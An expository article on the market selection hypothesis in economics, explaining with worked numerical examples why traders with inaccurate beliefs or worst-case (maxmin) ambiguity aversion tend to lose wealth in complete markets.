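# Market selection and the survival of ambiguity-averse traders

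## Market selection and ambiguity aversion: the question and the terms

The market selection hypothesis is the claim that markets shift wealth to traders with accurate beliefs until only those traders affect prices. People who misjudge the odds tend to lose money to people who judge them well, and a trader with no money left has no influence on prices. Ambiguity aversion is a preference for bets with known probabilities over otherwise similar bets with unknown ones. It is common, and many people who have it defend it after thinking it over. An ambiguity-averse trader's choices may not reflect any single set of beliefs, accurate or inaccurate, so it isn't obvious what the hypothesis implies about such a trader.

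### Where the hypothesis came from

The idea of market selection began as a defence of the theory of the firm. Textbooks assumed that firms maximize profits, and critics replied that managers have neither the information nor the tools to do the calculations. The economist Armen Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, conceded most of this. Under uncertainty every action has a range of possible outcomes, so "maximize profit" doesn't tell a manager which action to take. But an economist can still work out which firms will survive, because those that make profits stay and those that make losses disappear, whatever their managers were thinking. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, with gasoline stations on only one road. Someone who knows which road has the stations can predict where people will still be travelling.

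Alchian recognized that this shows little. To survive, a firm only needs to do better than its actual competitors, who may all be bad. Luck also matters a lot. Alchian thought that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to venturesome and lucky people rather than to careful people who gather facts.

Milton Friedman made a bolder version of the argument in 1953. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008), a survey of the field, quotes his claim that a business prospers when its behavior matches informed maximization of returns and otherwise loses resources. Economists may therefore assume maximization, he argued, because it sums up the conditions for survival. Friedman reasoned about speculators in the same way. The Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research's *Two Views of Speculation in Financial Markets* (2010) quotes his remark that calling speculation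 destabilizing is largely equivalent to saying that speculators lose money, since they would have to sell low and buy high on average. Tjalling Koopmans objected in 1957 that if natural selection is the reason for believing in profit maximization, economists should put selection itself into their models, since it leads to profit maximization only in certain circumstances.

In finance the argument was used more specifically to justify assuming that traders have correct beliefs. The usual formal account of rational choice under uncertainty is a set of axioms by the statistician Leonard Savage. Someone who obeys them acts as if maximizing expected utility under some probability distribution, but the axioms don't restrict which one. Blume and Easley show that any rule for turning past observations into a forecast fits some initial distribution. A trader who sees a thousand heads in a row and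 grows ever more certain that the next toss will be tails breaks none of the axioms. Since prices depend on beliefs, rationality in this sense puts hardly any restriction on prices. To get one, economists add the assumption of rational expectations, meaning that traders' beliefs are correct.

Learning doesn't guarantee that traders' beliefs are correct. A trader who learns by updating probabilities has to start with some, and assuming that these give the truth a positive probability is itself a restriction on beliefs. Market selection seemed to avoid this problem, since only a few traders would need to be right. Paul Cootner argued in 1964 that any group that forecast consistently better than average would accumulate wealth, so its forecasts would have more influence on the price, which would move closer to the true value. Blume and Easley, who named the market selection hypothesis, remark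 that people believed this for a long time without any apparent justification. When economists worked through the mathematics, they found that the argument holds in some markets, under conditions on saving and on the assets available, and fails in others.

### Ellsberg's urns

All of this assumes that a trader has a probability distribution, right or wrong. The standard reason for doubting that comes from Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), which describes two urns. Urn I holds 100 red and black balls in an undisclosed ratio. Urn II holds 50 of each. A bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from the chosen urn is the color bet on. Most people don't care which color they bet on in either urn. But they would rather bet on red from Urn II than on red from Urn I, and the same goes for black.

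No single probability fits these preferences. The first implies that the person thinks red in Urn I has a probability below one half, and the second implies the same about black. The two probabilities must add up to one, which is impossible if both are below one half.

A second example uses one urn, with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but also prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". If P denotes their probabilities, the first preference requires P(red) > P(black). The second requires P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), which reduces to P(black) > P(red) and contradicts the first. Both preferred bets have known probabilities of winning, one third for red and two thirds for "black or yellow".

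Ellsberg gathered his evidence informally, by asking people what they would do, and a small minority had the opposite preference. Some eminent economists, including Paul Samuelson, followed the axioms. Others, including Savage when Ellsberg last asked, broke them and decided to keep doing so after considering the contradiction. *Ambiguity and Asset Markets* (Epstein and Schneider, 2010) reports that many laboratory experiments have since confirmed the pattern. Epstein and Schneider don't regard it as a mistake, because they think it would be irrational for people with poor information to act as though it were good.

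Ellsberg called what sets Urn I apart "ambiguity", which depends on the amount, type and reliability of the information about the odds, and on whether that information is consistent. Economists now use the word for uncertainty about which probabilities apply, and use "risk" where the probabilities are known. A little evidence doesn't remove ambiguity. When Ellsberg supposed that people had already seen two or four balls from Urn I, split evenly between the colors, they lost some of their reluctance to bet on it but kept most of it.

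### Three models of ambiguity aversion

To study how such people fare in a market, economists need a formula for what they choose. A bet on red from Urn I is enough to compare the three main formulas. Winning has utility 1 and losing has utility 0, so the same bet on a fair coin is worth 1/2. In the formulas, h is a plan that gives an outcome in each state, u is the utility of an outcome, p is a probability distribution over states, and Eₚ is the average under p.

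**Maxmin.** Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989 that a person holds a set P of distributions and judges each plan by the one that makes it look worst:

U(h) = min over p in P of Eₚ[u(h)]

Suppose the person thinks the chance of red is between 1/3 and 2/3. The bet on red is worth 1/3. The bet on black is also worth 1/3, because the worst case for black is a 2/3 chance of red. A bet on a fair coin is worth 1/2, so the person prefers it to either, as in Ellsberg's example. If a coin toss decides which color the bet is on, the chance of winning is exactly 1/2 whatever the urn contains, and the bet is worth 1/2 again. So a maxmin trader will pay for anything that cancels out ambiguity, that is, for insurance.

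Epstein and Schneider answer the common complaint that the model describes paranoia. They say the set is subjective and needn't contain every distribution that is logically possible. Urn I might hold no red balls, but the person in this example never puts the chance of red below a third.

**Variational.** Here no distribution is simply in or out. The person considers all of them, but each carries a penalty c(p), which is large when p seems far-fetched:

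U(h) = min over p of { Eₚ[u(h)] + c(p) }

Maxmin is the special case in which the penalty is zero inside the set and infinite outside it. The other important case is the multiplier model, which Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought into economics from engineering. The person has a best guess p* and sets c(p) = θR(p‖p*). R is relative entropy, here the average log-likelihood lost per period by using p* if p were the truth. θ is small for someone who has little trust in the guess. With a best guess of one half and θ = 1, the bet on red is worth about 0.38. The person values it as if red had probability 0.27, and the penalty for moving that far from one half adds 0.11.

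The multiplier model has a peculiarity that matters for markets. The same minimum can be written as

U(h) = −θ log E*[exp(−u(h)/θ)]

where E* is the average under p*. This ranks plans exactly as expected utility does for someone who believes p* and has a more sharply curved utility function. As long as none of the bets on offer comes with objectively known odds (and financial assets rarely do), nobody could tell from a person's choices whether they distrust the model or just dislike risk more than most.

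**Smooth.** Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed in 2005 that a person has a probability μ over the possible distributions, and a separate curved function φ that expresses dislike of ambiguity:

U(h) = Σₚ μ(p) φ(Eₚ[u(h)])

Without φ's curvature, the person would average all the distributions into one and be an expected-utility trader. With it, a plan loses value when its expected utility varies a lot from one distribution to the next. If chances of 1/3 and 2/3 for red get equal weight and φ is the logarithm, the bet is worth as much as a sure utility of about 0.47. A more sharply curved φ lowers this value (a power function with ten times the logarithm's relative curvature gives 0.36). As the curvature increases without limit, the value approaches 1/3, the same as under maxmin.

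The order of the three numbers means little, since it depends on the parameters. The important difference for trading is in how the traders treat small bets. Suppose a trader with no exposure to the urn can buy or sell a claim that pays 1 if red comes up. A maxmin trader with the interval above buys it only for less than 1/3, sells it only for more than 2/3, and does nothing at prices in between. In the multiplier and smooth examples, the trader buys a little at any price below 1/2 and sells a little at any price above it, as an expected-utility trader with a probability of one half would.

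### The standard market

Most of the theory uses one model of a market, and Blume and Easley set it out in full. Time runs in periods without end. In each period one of a fixed number of states occurs, say rain or drought, according to a true probability that the traders may or may not know. There is one good, which everybody consumes. Each trader lives forever and receives some of the good in every period, in an amount that can depend on the state. An expected-utility trader i ranks consumption plans by

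Uᵢ(c) = Eᵢ[ Σₜ βᵢᵗ uᵢ(cₜ) ]

where Eᵢ is the average under the trader's own beliefs and cₜ is consumption at date t. The discount factor βᵢ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the trader gives next period's utility relative to this period's, and a higher one means more saving. The model also assumes that the last scraps of consumption are extremely valuable, so that nobody plans to end up with nothing in a state they think possible.

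Markets are complete when, for every observable state, traders can buy a claim that pays only in that state. A claim on rain tomorrow pays one unit if it rains and nothing otherwise. Traders can combine these claims into any pattern of payoffs they can afford, and the prices of the claims determine the price of any other asset.

The basic model keeps total resources between two fixed positive bounds, so the economy neither grows without limit nor shrinks to zero. If total resources are also the same in every state, there is no aggregate risk. When one trader has a bad harvest, another has a good one, so they can insure each other completely. A drought that hurts the whole economy creates aggregate risk, which at least one trader must bear.

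Without aggregate risk, if every trader believes that rain has probability 0.3, a claim on rain costs 0.3 times the price of a sure unit next period. That price is correct if 0.3 is the true probability. Blume and Easley also show that when one trader consumes nearly everything, prices nearly reflect that trader's beliefs, so long-run prices depend on who survives. With aggregate risk, it is harder to tell whether a price is correct, because a claim that pays in bad times is worth more than its probability alone would suggest.

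### Surviving, vanishing and dominating

A trader vanishes if their consumption goes to zero over time, and otherwise survives. In a growing economy, the trader's share of total consumption is the sensible measure, and some papers track wealth instead of consumption. A trader dominates if they survive and all others vanish.

Papers differ slightly over what counts as survival. Blume and Easley require only that the limit superior of consumption be above zero, which means that consumption keeps returning to some positive level, however rarely. A stricter definition requires the trader's share to stay above some positive floor. A trader who consumes a tenth of the economy's resources at dates 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and a share that shrinks toward zero at other dates, survives by the first definition but not by the second. Blume and Easley call such a survivor negligible. The results usually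 hold "almost surely" (with probability one).

Nobody in this market cheats the traders who vanish, and vanishing need not be a misfortune. An impatient trader may have consumed more early on, leaving less for later, and would make the same choice again. Survival measures influence over the distant future, which is what matters for long-run prices, but we can infer little from it about which traders were better off.

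### Why the two subjects meet

Financial economists took up ambiguity aversion because the older models fitted the data badly. Beker (2016) notes in *Asset Prices, Market Selection and Belief Heterogeneity* that models with a single representative expected-utility trader can't reproduce observed asset prices with reasonable parameter values. For instance, stocks have returned far more than bonds, by a wider margin than ordinary risk aversion seems to explain. Investors who dislike ambiguity would demand extra return for holding assets whose odds they don't know. Economists have used the same idea to explain why people hold so few foreign shares and why many own no shares at all.

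But these explanations typically assume that everyone in the market is ambiguity averse. If the market also includes a few expected-utility traders who know the true probabilities, the market selection hypothesis implies that the ambiguity-averse traders may be driven out. Their caution could then explain prices only for a while. Competition would favor people who commit to one precise set of probabilities, at least when those probabilities are right, over people who admit that they don't know them.

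There is a simple argument that markets drive out ambiguity-averse traders. An ambiguity-averse trader who bears some of the risk often makes the same choices as an expected-utility trader whose beliefs are pessimistic, and therefore wrong. Scott Condie concluded in 2008 that maxmin traders are roughly in this position and do not survive, except in economies that have no aggregate risk. But the argument leaves out the effect that ambiguity can have on how much a trader saves. In *Survival with ambiguity* (2015), Guerdjikova and Sciubba found conditions under which ambiguity-averse traders drive out expected-utility traders whose beliefs are correct.

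## How traders with inaccurate beliefs lose their wealth

Economists know fairly precisely when the market selection hypothesis holds for expected-utility traders. If markets are complete and total resources stay within fixed bounds, only a trader's discount factor and the accuracy of their beliefs affect whether they survive in the long run. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, proved that among equally patient traders, those with accurate beliefs drive out the rest. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to any Pareto optimal allocation, meaning one where nobody could gain without somebody else losing.

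### A bet on a coin

Suppose a fair coin decides the state in each period. One trader knows the coin is fair, while the other always believes that heads has probability 0.6. Both have logarithmic utility, the same discount factor β and the same initial wealth.

In their 2008 survey, Blume and Easley show that each such trader consumes a fraction 1 − β of their wealth every period and spends the rest on claims, in proportion to their beliefs. So the accurate trader splits the money equally between heads and tails, while the mistaken trader puts 60% on heads and 40% on tails. The price of a claim on heads, as a fraction of the cost of a sure unit, is the average of the two traders' beliefs weighted by wealth, which is 0.55 at the start.

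If the coin lands heads, the mistaken trader's share of total wealth rises from 50 to 54.5 percent. If it lands tails, their share falls to 44.4 percent, a slightly larger change. One head and one tail, in either order, multiply their wealth relative to the other trader's by (0.6 × 0.4)/(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.96, a 4 percent loss. A fair coin produces about as many heads as tails, so these losses accumulate.

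Wealth shares here follow the same formula as Bayes' rule. Suppose an observer starts by giving equal probability to two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 0.5 and that it is 0.6, and updates after every toss. At each date the observer's probabilities equal the two traders' wealth shares, and the observer's forecast for the next toss equals the price. The price therefore moves toward 0.5 as if someone were learning, although neither trader learns. But it can't end up more accurate than the most accurate trader's belief. If the closest belief in the market were 0.55, the price would settle at 0.55.

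### The general argument

Logarithmic utility makes the example easy to compute, but the result doesn't depend on it. Let q(s) be the price today of a claim to one unit of consumption tomorrow in state s. If trader i buys a little more of this claim, it costs them q(s)uᵢ′(cᵢ,ₜ) in utility per unit, where uᵢ′ is marginal utility, the value of a little extra consumption. It brings an expected gain tomorrow of βᵢpᵢ(s)uᵢ′(cᵢ,ₜ₊₁), where pᵢ(s) is the probability the trader gives to s. If the gain were larger than the cost the trader would buy more, and if it were smaller they would sell. So at the plan they choose,

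q(s) = βᵢ pᵢ(s) uᵢ′(cᵢ,ₜ₊₁) / uᵢ′(cᵢ,ₜ)

The right-hand side is the trader's marginal rate of substitution, the amount of consumption today that they would give up for a unit tomorrow in state s. Since traders 1 and 2 face the same price, their rates must be equal. Let Mₜ be trader 2's marginal utility divided by trader 1's at date t, which is high when trader 2 is short of consumption compared with trader 1. Equating the two rates and rearranging gives

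Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ × (β₁/β₂) × (p₁(s)/p₂(s))

So M goes up whenever a state occurs that trader 1 thought more likely than trader 2 did, and it also goes up steadily if trader 1 is more patient. Multiplying these changes together from the start to date t gives

Mₜ = M₀ × (β₁/β₂)ᵗ × (P₁/P₂)

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the two traders' beliefs gave in advance to the whole sequence of states that occurred. Statisticians call P₁/P₂ a likelihood ratio, and use it to compare two hypotheses in the light of data.

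To see where M goes in the long run, take logarithms and divide by t. Suppose each period's state is an independent draw from a true distribution p. By the law of large numbers, the average of log(p₁(s)/p₂(s)) over time approaches its expected value under p. That value is a difference between two relative entropies. Relative entropy, the average log-likelihood lost per period by using a belief pᵢ instead of the truth, has the formula

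R(p‖pᵢ) = Σₛ p(s) log[p(s)/pᵢ(s)]

It equals zero if the belief is correct and is positive otherwise. With this notation,

(1/t) log Mₜ → [log β₁ − R(p‖p₁)] − [log β₂ − R(p‖p₂)]

Blume and Easley call the quantity in each pair of brackets the trader's survival index. If trader 1's index is higher, M grows exponentially, and trader 2's consumption goes to zero. In a market with many traders, every trader whose index is below the highest vanishes with probability one. If only one trader has the highest index, that trader dominates, and prices come to reflect that trader's beliefs.

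### What an error costs

For the trader who believes 0.6 when the truth is 0.5, relative entropy is

0.5 log(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.0204

With logarithmic utility, the mistaken trader's wealth relative to the accurate trader's typically falls by about 2 percent per period (a factor of e^(−0.0204)). If the two start with equal wealth, the mistaken trader typically holds 11.5 percent of the total after 100 periods and about 0.004 percent after 500.

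"Typically" here means that heads and tails come up equally often, but luck can matter for a long time. The mistaken trader is ahead whenever more than about 55 percent of the tosses are heads. The chance of that is about one in seven after 100 tosses and about 1 percent after 500.

da Silva (2015), in *Survival and Uncertainty through Variational Preferences*, works through the same case for an error of any size. If a trader's probability for a fair coin is off by ε, the loss per period comes to −½ log(1 − 4ε²), or roughly 2ε². Halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter, so a trader who believes 0.55 loses only about 0.005 per period. Competition punishes large errors much faster than small ones. da Silva's example also has aggregate risk, but this doesn't save the mistaken trader.

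### How accurate a trader has to be

Beliefs that approach the truth over time are harder to analyze than a fixed wrong belief, because the trader's survival depends on how quickly they approach it. In Sandroni's theorem, as Beker states it, a trader "eventually makes accurate predictions" if the gap between their probabilities and the true ones shrinks to zero for all future events at once, including events that concern the whole infinite future. If discount factors are equal and at least one trader meets this demanding standard, then those who meet it survive and all others vanish.

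One of Beker's examples shows that a trader can fail the standard even as their forecasts improve. A coin always lands heads, and in period t the trader gives heads a probability of 1 − 1/t. The forecast error goes to zero, but the product of the trader's probabilities from period 2 through period t is 1/t, which also goes to zero. So the trader vanishes if someone else in the market knows that the coin always lands heads. If the forecasts were 1 − 1/t² instead, the product would approach one half and the trader would survive.

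Traders who learn sensibly from data also lose wealth to those who already know the truth. Suppose a trader doesn't know a coin's chance of heads, initially treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and updates by Bayes' rule. If the coin is fair, this trader's estimate converges to 0.5. Suppose also that the other trader knew the chance from the start, and that both are equally patient, have logarithmic utility and start with equal wealth. The learner's share of wealth would typically be about 11 percent after 100 tosses, 5 percent after 500 and 1 percent after 10,000. Over the first 100 tosses, the learner loses about as much as a trader who always believes the chance is 0.6, but over longer periods the learner loses far less.

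Blume and Easley proved more generally that, among equally patient Bayesians whose models include the truth, those with more parameters to estimate vanish if others have fewer. By date t, a Bayesian who has to estimate d unknown parameters has lost about (d/2) log t in log-likelihood compared with someone who knows them. The survival index doesn't reflect this loss, because log t divided by t goes to zero. A trader whose beliefs converge to the truth can therefore vanish if a competitor started out knowing more. When all the traders have the same number of parameters to estimate, their losses grow at the same rate, so this mechanism doesn't determine who survives.

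The theorems don't cover every way of learning. According to Beker, he and Emilio Espino showed in 2011 that a trader who never learns the truth can survive even though another trader learns it.

### Patience can make up for bad beliefs

The survival index depends on both the discount factor and relative entropy, so greater patience can offset less accurate beliefs. Suppose the trader who believes the probability is 0.6 has a discount factor of 0.97 and the accurate trader has one of 0.95. The mistaken trader's index is log 0.97 − 0.0204 ≈ −0.0509, slightly above the accurate trader's index of log 0.95 ≈ −0.0513. The mistaken trader would need a discount factor of about 0.9696 to break even.

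The accurate trader therefore vanishes in the long run, but the difference between the indices is too small to matter in practice. With logarithmic utility, about 230,000 periods must pass before its effect on relative consumption is as large as one standard deviation of the effect of luck. With a discount factor of 0.98, the mistaken trader would dominate much sooner. In an economy without aggregate risk, the price of a claim on heads would then approach 0.6 of the price of a sure unit and remain wrong permanently.

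The market selection hypothesis thus requires traders to be equally patient, or at least the accurate ones not to be the impatient ones. Blume and Easley (2010), in *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics*, list a correlation between discount factors and beliefs among the reasons the hypothesis can fail. If overconfident traders also saved heavily, for example, they might gain wealth despite their inaccurate beliefs. A trader's survival therefore depends on saving as well as beliefs, which is why the effect of ambiguity on saving matters so much.

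Two equally patient traders who put the probability of heads at 0.4 and 0.6 are exactly tied if the coin is fair, because their forecasts are equally bad. Neither gains on the other on average, so the logarithm of their relative marginal utility follows a random walk. If they are alone in the market, each holds nearly all the wealth at some dates, and this recurs forever, so the price keeps swinging between values close to 0.4 and close to 0.6. Blume and Easley also found that with four or more states and different discount factors, a trader can tie for the highest index and still vanish. This can happen to a trader with moderate beliefs among more patient traders who err in different directions, because any run of chance outcomes benefits one of the others more.

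### Why risk aversion drops out

Utility functions enter the formula for M only through marginal utilities, and they don't appear in the limit of (1/t) log M. To get from M to consumption, Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, use an upper bound F on the economy's total resources. If M goes to infinity, then either trader 2's marginal utility goes to infinity or trader 1's goes to zero. Trader 1 can never consume more than F, so trader 1's marginal utility never falls below u₁′(F), which is positive. Trader 2's marginal utility must therefore go to infinity, which happens only if trader 2's consumption goes to zero.

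Risk aversion affects how quickly the mistaken trader loses wealth. Suppose both traders in the coin example had a relative risk aversion of 4 instead of 1, the value for logarithmic utility. The ratio of marginal utilities would be the same as before, but would now equal the ratio of consumption raised to the fourth power. If the traders started with equal consumption, the mistaken one would typically still consume 37.5 percent of the total after 100 periods and about 7 percent after 500. More cautious people make smaller bets on the same disagreement, so they lose more slowly, although they still lose everything in the end.

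The argument fails if total resources grow without limit, because trader 1's marginal utility can then go to zero. Muraviev (2012) found in *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses* that risk aversion affects survival in a growing economy.

### Why the proof needs complete markets

The derivation sets the two traders' marginal rates of substitution equal in each state because both traders can buy or sell a claim on that state alone at the same price. If the only asset instead pays different amounts after heads and tails, its price equals a weighted sum of each trader's marginal rates of substitution in the two states. The traders' sums can then be equal while their rates in each state differ, so M need not follow the likelihood ratio.

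Blume and Easley need only Pareto optimality, which complete markets guarantee. Without it, a trader may have no way to bet against someone else's mistake, and the market selection hypothesis can fail.

### Fixed rules and the Kelly bet

Older work started from rules for investing instead of preferences. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries the results of baseball games before the bookmakers stop taking bets. The teams are evenly matched, so the gambler can bet at even money, but the wire is right only, say, 60 percent of the time.

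If the gambler bets everything on each game, expected capital grows by 20 percent per bet, which is the fastest possible. But a single loss is ruin, and the chance of still having any money after ten bets is 0.6 percent. Kelly therefore looked at the growth rate of capital in the long run. A gambler who bets a fraction f of their capital each time has, with probability one, a growth rate per bet of

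G = 0.6 log(1 + f) + 0.4 log(1 − f)

which is highest at f = 0.2. At that fraction capital grows by about 2 percent per bet. With several possible outcomes, the equivalent rule is to divide all of one's capital among them in proportion to their probabilities. If the bookmaker takes no cut, the gambler can ignore the posted odds completely. The accurate trader in the coin example does just this.

The logarithm appears in Kelly's rule because winnings multiply from one bet to the next, so their logarithms add up and the law of large numbers applies to the sum. Kelly insisted that it has nothing to do with how much the gambler values money. In his example, a gambler who could bet only one dollar a week, without reinvesting winnings, should maximize expected winnings instead. Kelly proved that maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth eventually beats any other fixed way of dividing the money,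 but he did not show how it performs against rules that change over time.

In a market, the odds depend on what everyone else is doing. Blume and Easley extended the idea to markets in 1992, in a model where each trader follows one rule for how much to save and another for dividing the savings among claims. According to Blume and Easley's summary in *Market Competition and Selection* (2007), a trader whose rule always gives the highest expected growth rate of wealth share wins. A trader who saves at least as large a fraction as anyone else and divides the savings according to the true probabilities has the highest possible rate. An expected-utility trader with logarithmic utility, correct beliefs and a high enough discount factor would do this.

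Sandroni points out that if nobody follows that rule, the traders who prosper most in the 1992 model are not necessarily the ones with the best forecasts. Suppose heads has probability 0.6, and claims on heads and tails have the same price. A trader who knows this but has a relative risk aversion of one half puts 69 percent of their savings on heads. A trader with logarithmic utility who wrongly believes the probability is 0.65 puts 65 percent on heads, which is closer to the Kelly division of 60 percent. If both save the same fraction of their wealth, the mistaken trader gains on the accurate one by about 1.4 percent per period for as long as the prices stay equal.

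Sandroni removed this exception by letting traders choose how much to save. Accurate traders with unusual attitudes to risk still divide their savings differently from the Kelly rule. But if markets are complete and resources are bounded, the theorem guarantees that these traders survive against equally patient rivals, so they must save enough to make up for whatever they lose through their choice of assets.

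Bradford DeLong, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann showed in 1990 that "noise traders", who trade on signals that carry no information, can earn higher expected returns than well-informed traders because they take more risk. But higher expected returns don't imply survival, which depends on long-run growth. Suppose again that a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, prices are equal and traders have logarithmic utility. A trader who believes the probability of heads is 0.8 has an expected return of 12 percent on their savings, against 4 percent for a trader who knows the truth. Yet the overconfident trader's invested money typically shrinks by 8 percent per period, while the accurate trader's grows by 2 percent. The overconfident trader's average is high because of a very small chance of an enormous fortune.

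In 1991 the same four economists suggested that noise traders might survive as a group because of those few fortunes, even if nearly all of them fail. Blume and Easley reply that this depends on assuming infinitely many traders before looking at the long run. With any finite number, each noise trader's share of wealth goes to zero with probability one, so their combined share does too.

### Surviving, doing well and being rational

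The trader who believes the probability is 0.6 obeys all of Savage's axioms. They expect their wealth to grow relative to the accurate trader's by 0.6 log(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.0201 per period, which is nearly the same as the rate at which it actually shrinks. Since the accurate trader expects it to shrink, each trader expects the other to vanish.

In Blume and Easley's explanation of the theorem, a trader who is sure that a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time gives zero probability, over an infinite future, to every sequence in which it lands heads half the time. If markets are complete, the trader willingly sells all their distant consumption in those sequences to buy more in the ones they believe in. If the coin is in fact fair, they have no distant consumption left.

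It is hard to judge whether such trades make people better off, because each party expects to gain and their beliefs can't both be right. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to rank market structures when beliefs differ, and uses it to consider restrictions such as borrowing limits and transaction costs. The restrictions that hinder market selection might sometimes protect people from their own mistakes.

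An impatient trader with correct beliefs vanishes because they choose to consume more of their wealth early. Suppose two traders know that a coin is fair, have logarithmic utility and start with equal wealth, but the impatient trader has a discount factor of 0.95 and the patient one 0.97. The impatient trader consumes 5 percent of their wealth in the first period, and the patient trader consumes 3 percent. The impatient trader's consumption then falls by about 2 percent per period relative to the patient trader's, however the coin lands. The impatient trader consumes more than the patient one for about 25 periods and less from then on. After another few hundred periods, they consume almost nothing.

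## Why traders who plan for the worst case usually vanish

Condie (2008), in *Living with ambiguity*, studied whether maxmin traders survive in the standard market against an expected-utility trader who knows the true probabilities. Maxmin traders usually vanish if all traders are equally patient and aggregate risk persists. This can happen even when the set of distributions a maxmin trader considers includes the true one.

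A trader who plans for the worst case usually vanishes even when her beliefs are correct. Suppose the true chance of a bad harvest is 1/2 and she thinks it lies between 1/3 and 2/3. She is right, but her wealth depends on her trades, and she usually trades as if she were sure the chance was a number other than 1/2.

### Effective beliefs

Suppose a maxmin trader's plan leaves her worse off in a drought than in a good year. The worst distribution in her set is then the one that makes drought most likely. A small change to the plan doesn't alter which distribution is worst, so she uses that one to judge the change. She therefore satisfies the same equation linking prices, beliefs and marginal utilities as an expected-utility trader who believes that distribution. It is her effective belief, the single distribution an expected-utility trader would need to make the same choices. Guerdjikova and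 Sciubba note that Luca Rigotti, Chris Shannon and Tomasz Strzalecki showed in 2008 how to find effective beliefs in all the known models of ambiguity aversion.

The argument about likelihood ratios then applies to effective beliefs instead of actual ones. da Silva proves that a trader facing an equally patient rival with correct beliefs survives only if the forecasts implied by her effective beliefs converge to the true probabilities. A maxmin trader can't make up for inaccurate forecasts by saving like a more patient person, because taking the worst case moves probability from one state to another without changing her discount factor.

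A trader's effective belief depends on her consumption plan, which in turn depends on prices and on who else is in the market. She can therefore act on different probabilities in different markets, even if her set of distributions stays the same. If her plan gives her the same consumption in every state, it has the same expected utility under every distribution in her set, so none is the worst. Her effective belief is then whichever distribution in the set makes that plan optimal for her at market prices.

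### A fair coin and two levels of resources

da Silva's example has two traders and a fair coin that decides each period's total resources, which are 1 in the poor state and 1 + d in the rich state. Both traders have logarithmic utility and the same discount factor. The rival is an expected-utility trader who knows that the coin is fair. The maxmin trader thinks the probability of the poor state is somewhere between 1/3 and 2/3.

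Suppose she insures herself fully and consumes c in both states. The rival consumes what is left, which is 1 − c in the poor state and 1 + d − c in the rich one. With logarithmic utility, marginal utility is one divided by consumption. Since the rival thinks the two states are equally likely, the prices of the two claims must satisfy

q(poor)/q(rich) = (1 + d − c)/(1 − c)

Her own marginal utility is the same in both states, so this ratio must also equal her effective odds on the poor state. The ratio is above 1 whenever d is positive, so her effective belief exaggerates the chance of the poor state, even though she bears no risk next period.

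Her set of beliefs puts the odds of the poor state at 2 to 1 at most. If full insurance would push the price ratio above 2, it is too expensive even for her, and she accepts some risk. She is then worse off in the poor state, so her effective belief gives that state the highest probability in the set, 2/3.

With d = 1, resources are twice as large in the rich state. The price ratio would exceed 2 for any positive c, so she always bears some risk and always acts on 2/3. The relative entropy is

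0.5 log(0.5/(2/3)) + 0.5 log(0.5/(1/3)) ≈ 0.059

One poor and one rich period, in either order, multiply her consumption relative to the rival's by 8/9. If they start with equal consumption, she typically consumes less than 0.3 percent as much as the rival after 100 periods.

With d = 0.1, she insures fully unless she would consume more than 0.9, which is nearly everything. If she consumes 0.5, the price ratio is 1.2, her effective probability for the poor state is 0.545, and she loses about 0.004 per period. As her share shrinks, the ratio falls toward 1.1, her effective probability toward 0.524, and her loss toward 0.0011. At a loss of 0.0011 per period, her consumption takes about 600 periods to halve relative to the rival's.

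### What insurance costs

A trader who consumes the same amount in both states can lose wealth to one who doesn't, because her insurance costs more than it would at fair odds. When her share is tiny, the rival bears nearly all the aggregate risk and is 10 percent better off in the rich state than in the poor one. A claim on the poor state therefore costs 10 percent more than a claim on the rich state, although the two states are equally likely.

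A trader with logarithmic utility who knows the odds spends the same amount on each claim and gets 10 percent more consumption in the rich state. The maxmin trader spends 52.4 percent of her savings on the poor state and 47.6 percent on the rich one, which buys equal consumption in both. Relative to the logarithmic trader, she gains about 4.8 percent if the poor state occurs and loses about 4.8 percent if the rich one does. After one poor state and one rich state, she is down 0.23 percent.

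Her consumption is certain one period ahead, but it varies over time. If the current state is poor, next period's consumption will be 4.8 percent higher than today's, and if it is rich, 4.8 percent lower. After one rise and one fall, her consumption is slightly lower than where it started. She is like a householder who insures against everything at premiums above the expected claims, while a neighbor collects those premiums and can afford the occasional bad year.

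Without aggregate risk, d is zero and the price ratio is 1, so the traders can swap individual risks at fair odds. The maxmin trader insures fully, her effective belief is 1/2 and she survives. But the rival also consumes the same in both states, and prices are what they would be if everyone were an expected-utility trader with correct beliefs. As Beker summarizes Condie's result, maxmin traders survive against such rivals only if the truth is in the interior of their set and they are completely insured. They therefore never affect prices in the long run.

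The condition on the set matters even where insurance is fair. Suppose a fair coin decides which trader has the good harvest, total resources are fixed, and the maxmin trader thinks the chance of heads is between 0.6 and 0.8. A claim on heads looks cheap under every distribution she considers, so she buys extra. She is then worse off after tails, so her worst case is the lowest chance of heads in her set, 0.6. She loses wealth at the same rate as an expected-utility trader who is sure the chance is 0.6.

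The exception is when the truth is the worst case in her set. If she thinks the poor state has a probability between 1/3 and 1/2, and the true probability is 1/2, she bears her share of the aggregate risk and survives without being fully insured. Da Silva's general version of the theorem excludes this case by requiring her set to include every distribution close to the truth. A trader whose range extends both above and below the true probability meets that requirement, and this seems the natural case for someone who admits to not knowing the odds.

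### How slowly she vanishes

da Silva's maxmin trader picks her worst case by looking only at next period's utility. A maxmin trader who plans for her whole life, as in the standard definition, has less to fear from one poor period, because it is only a small part of the future.

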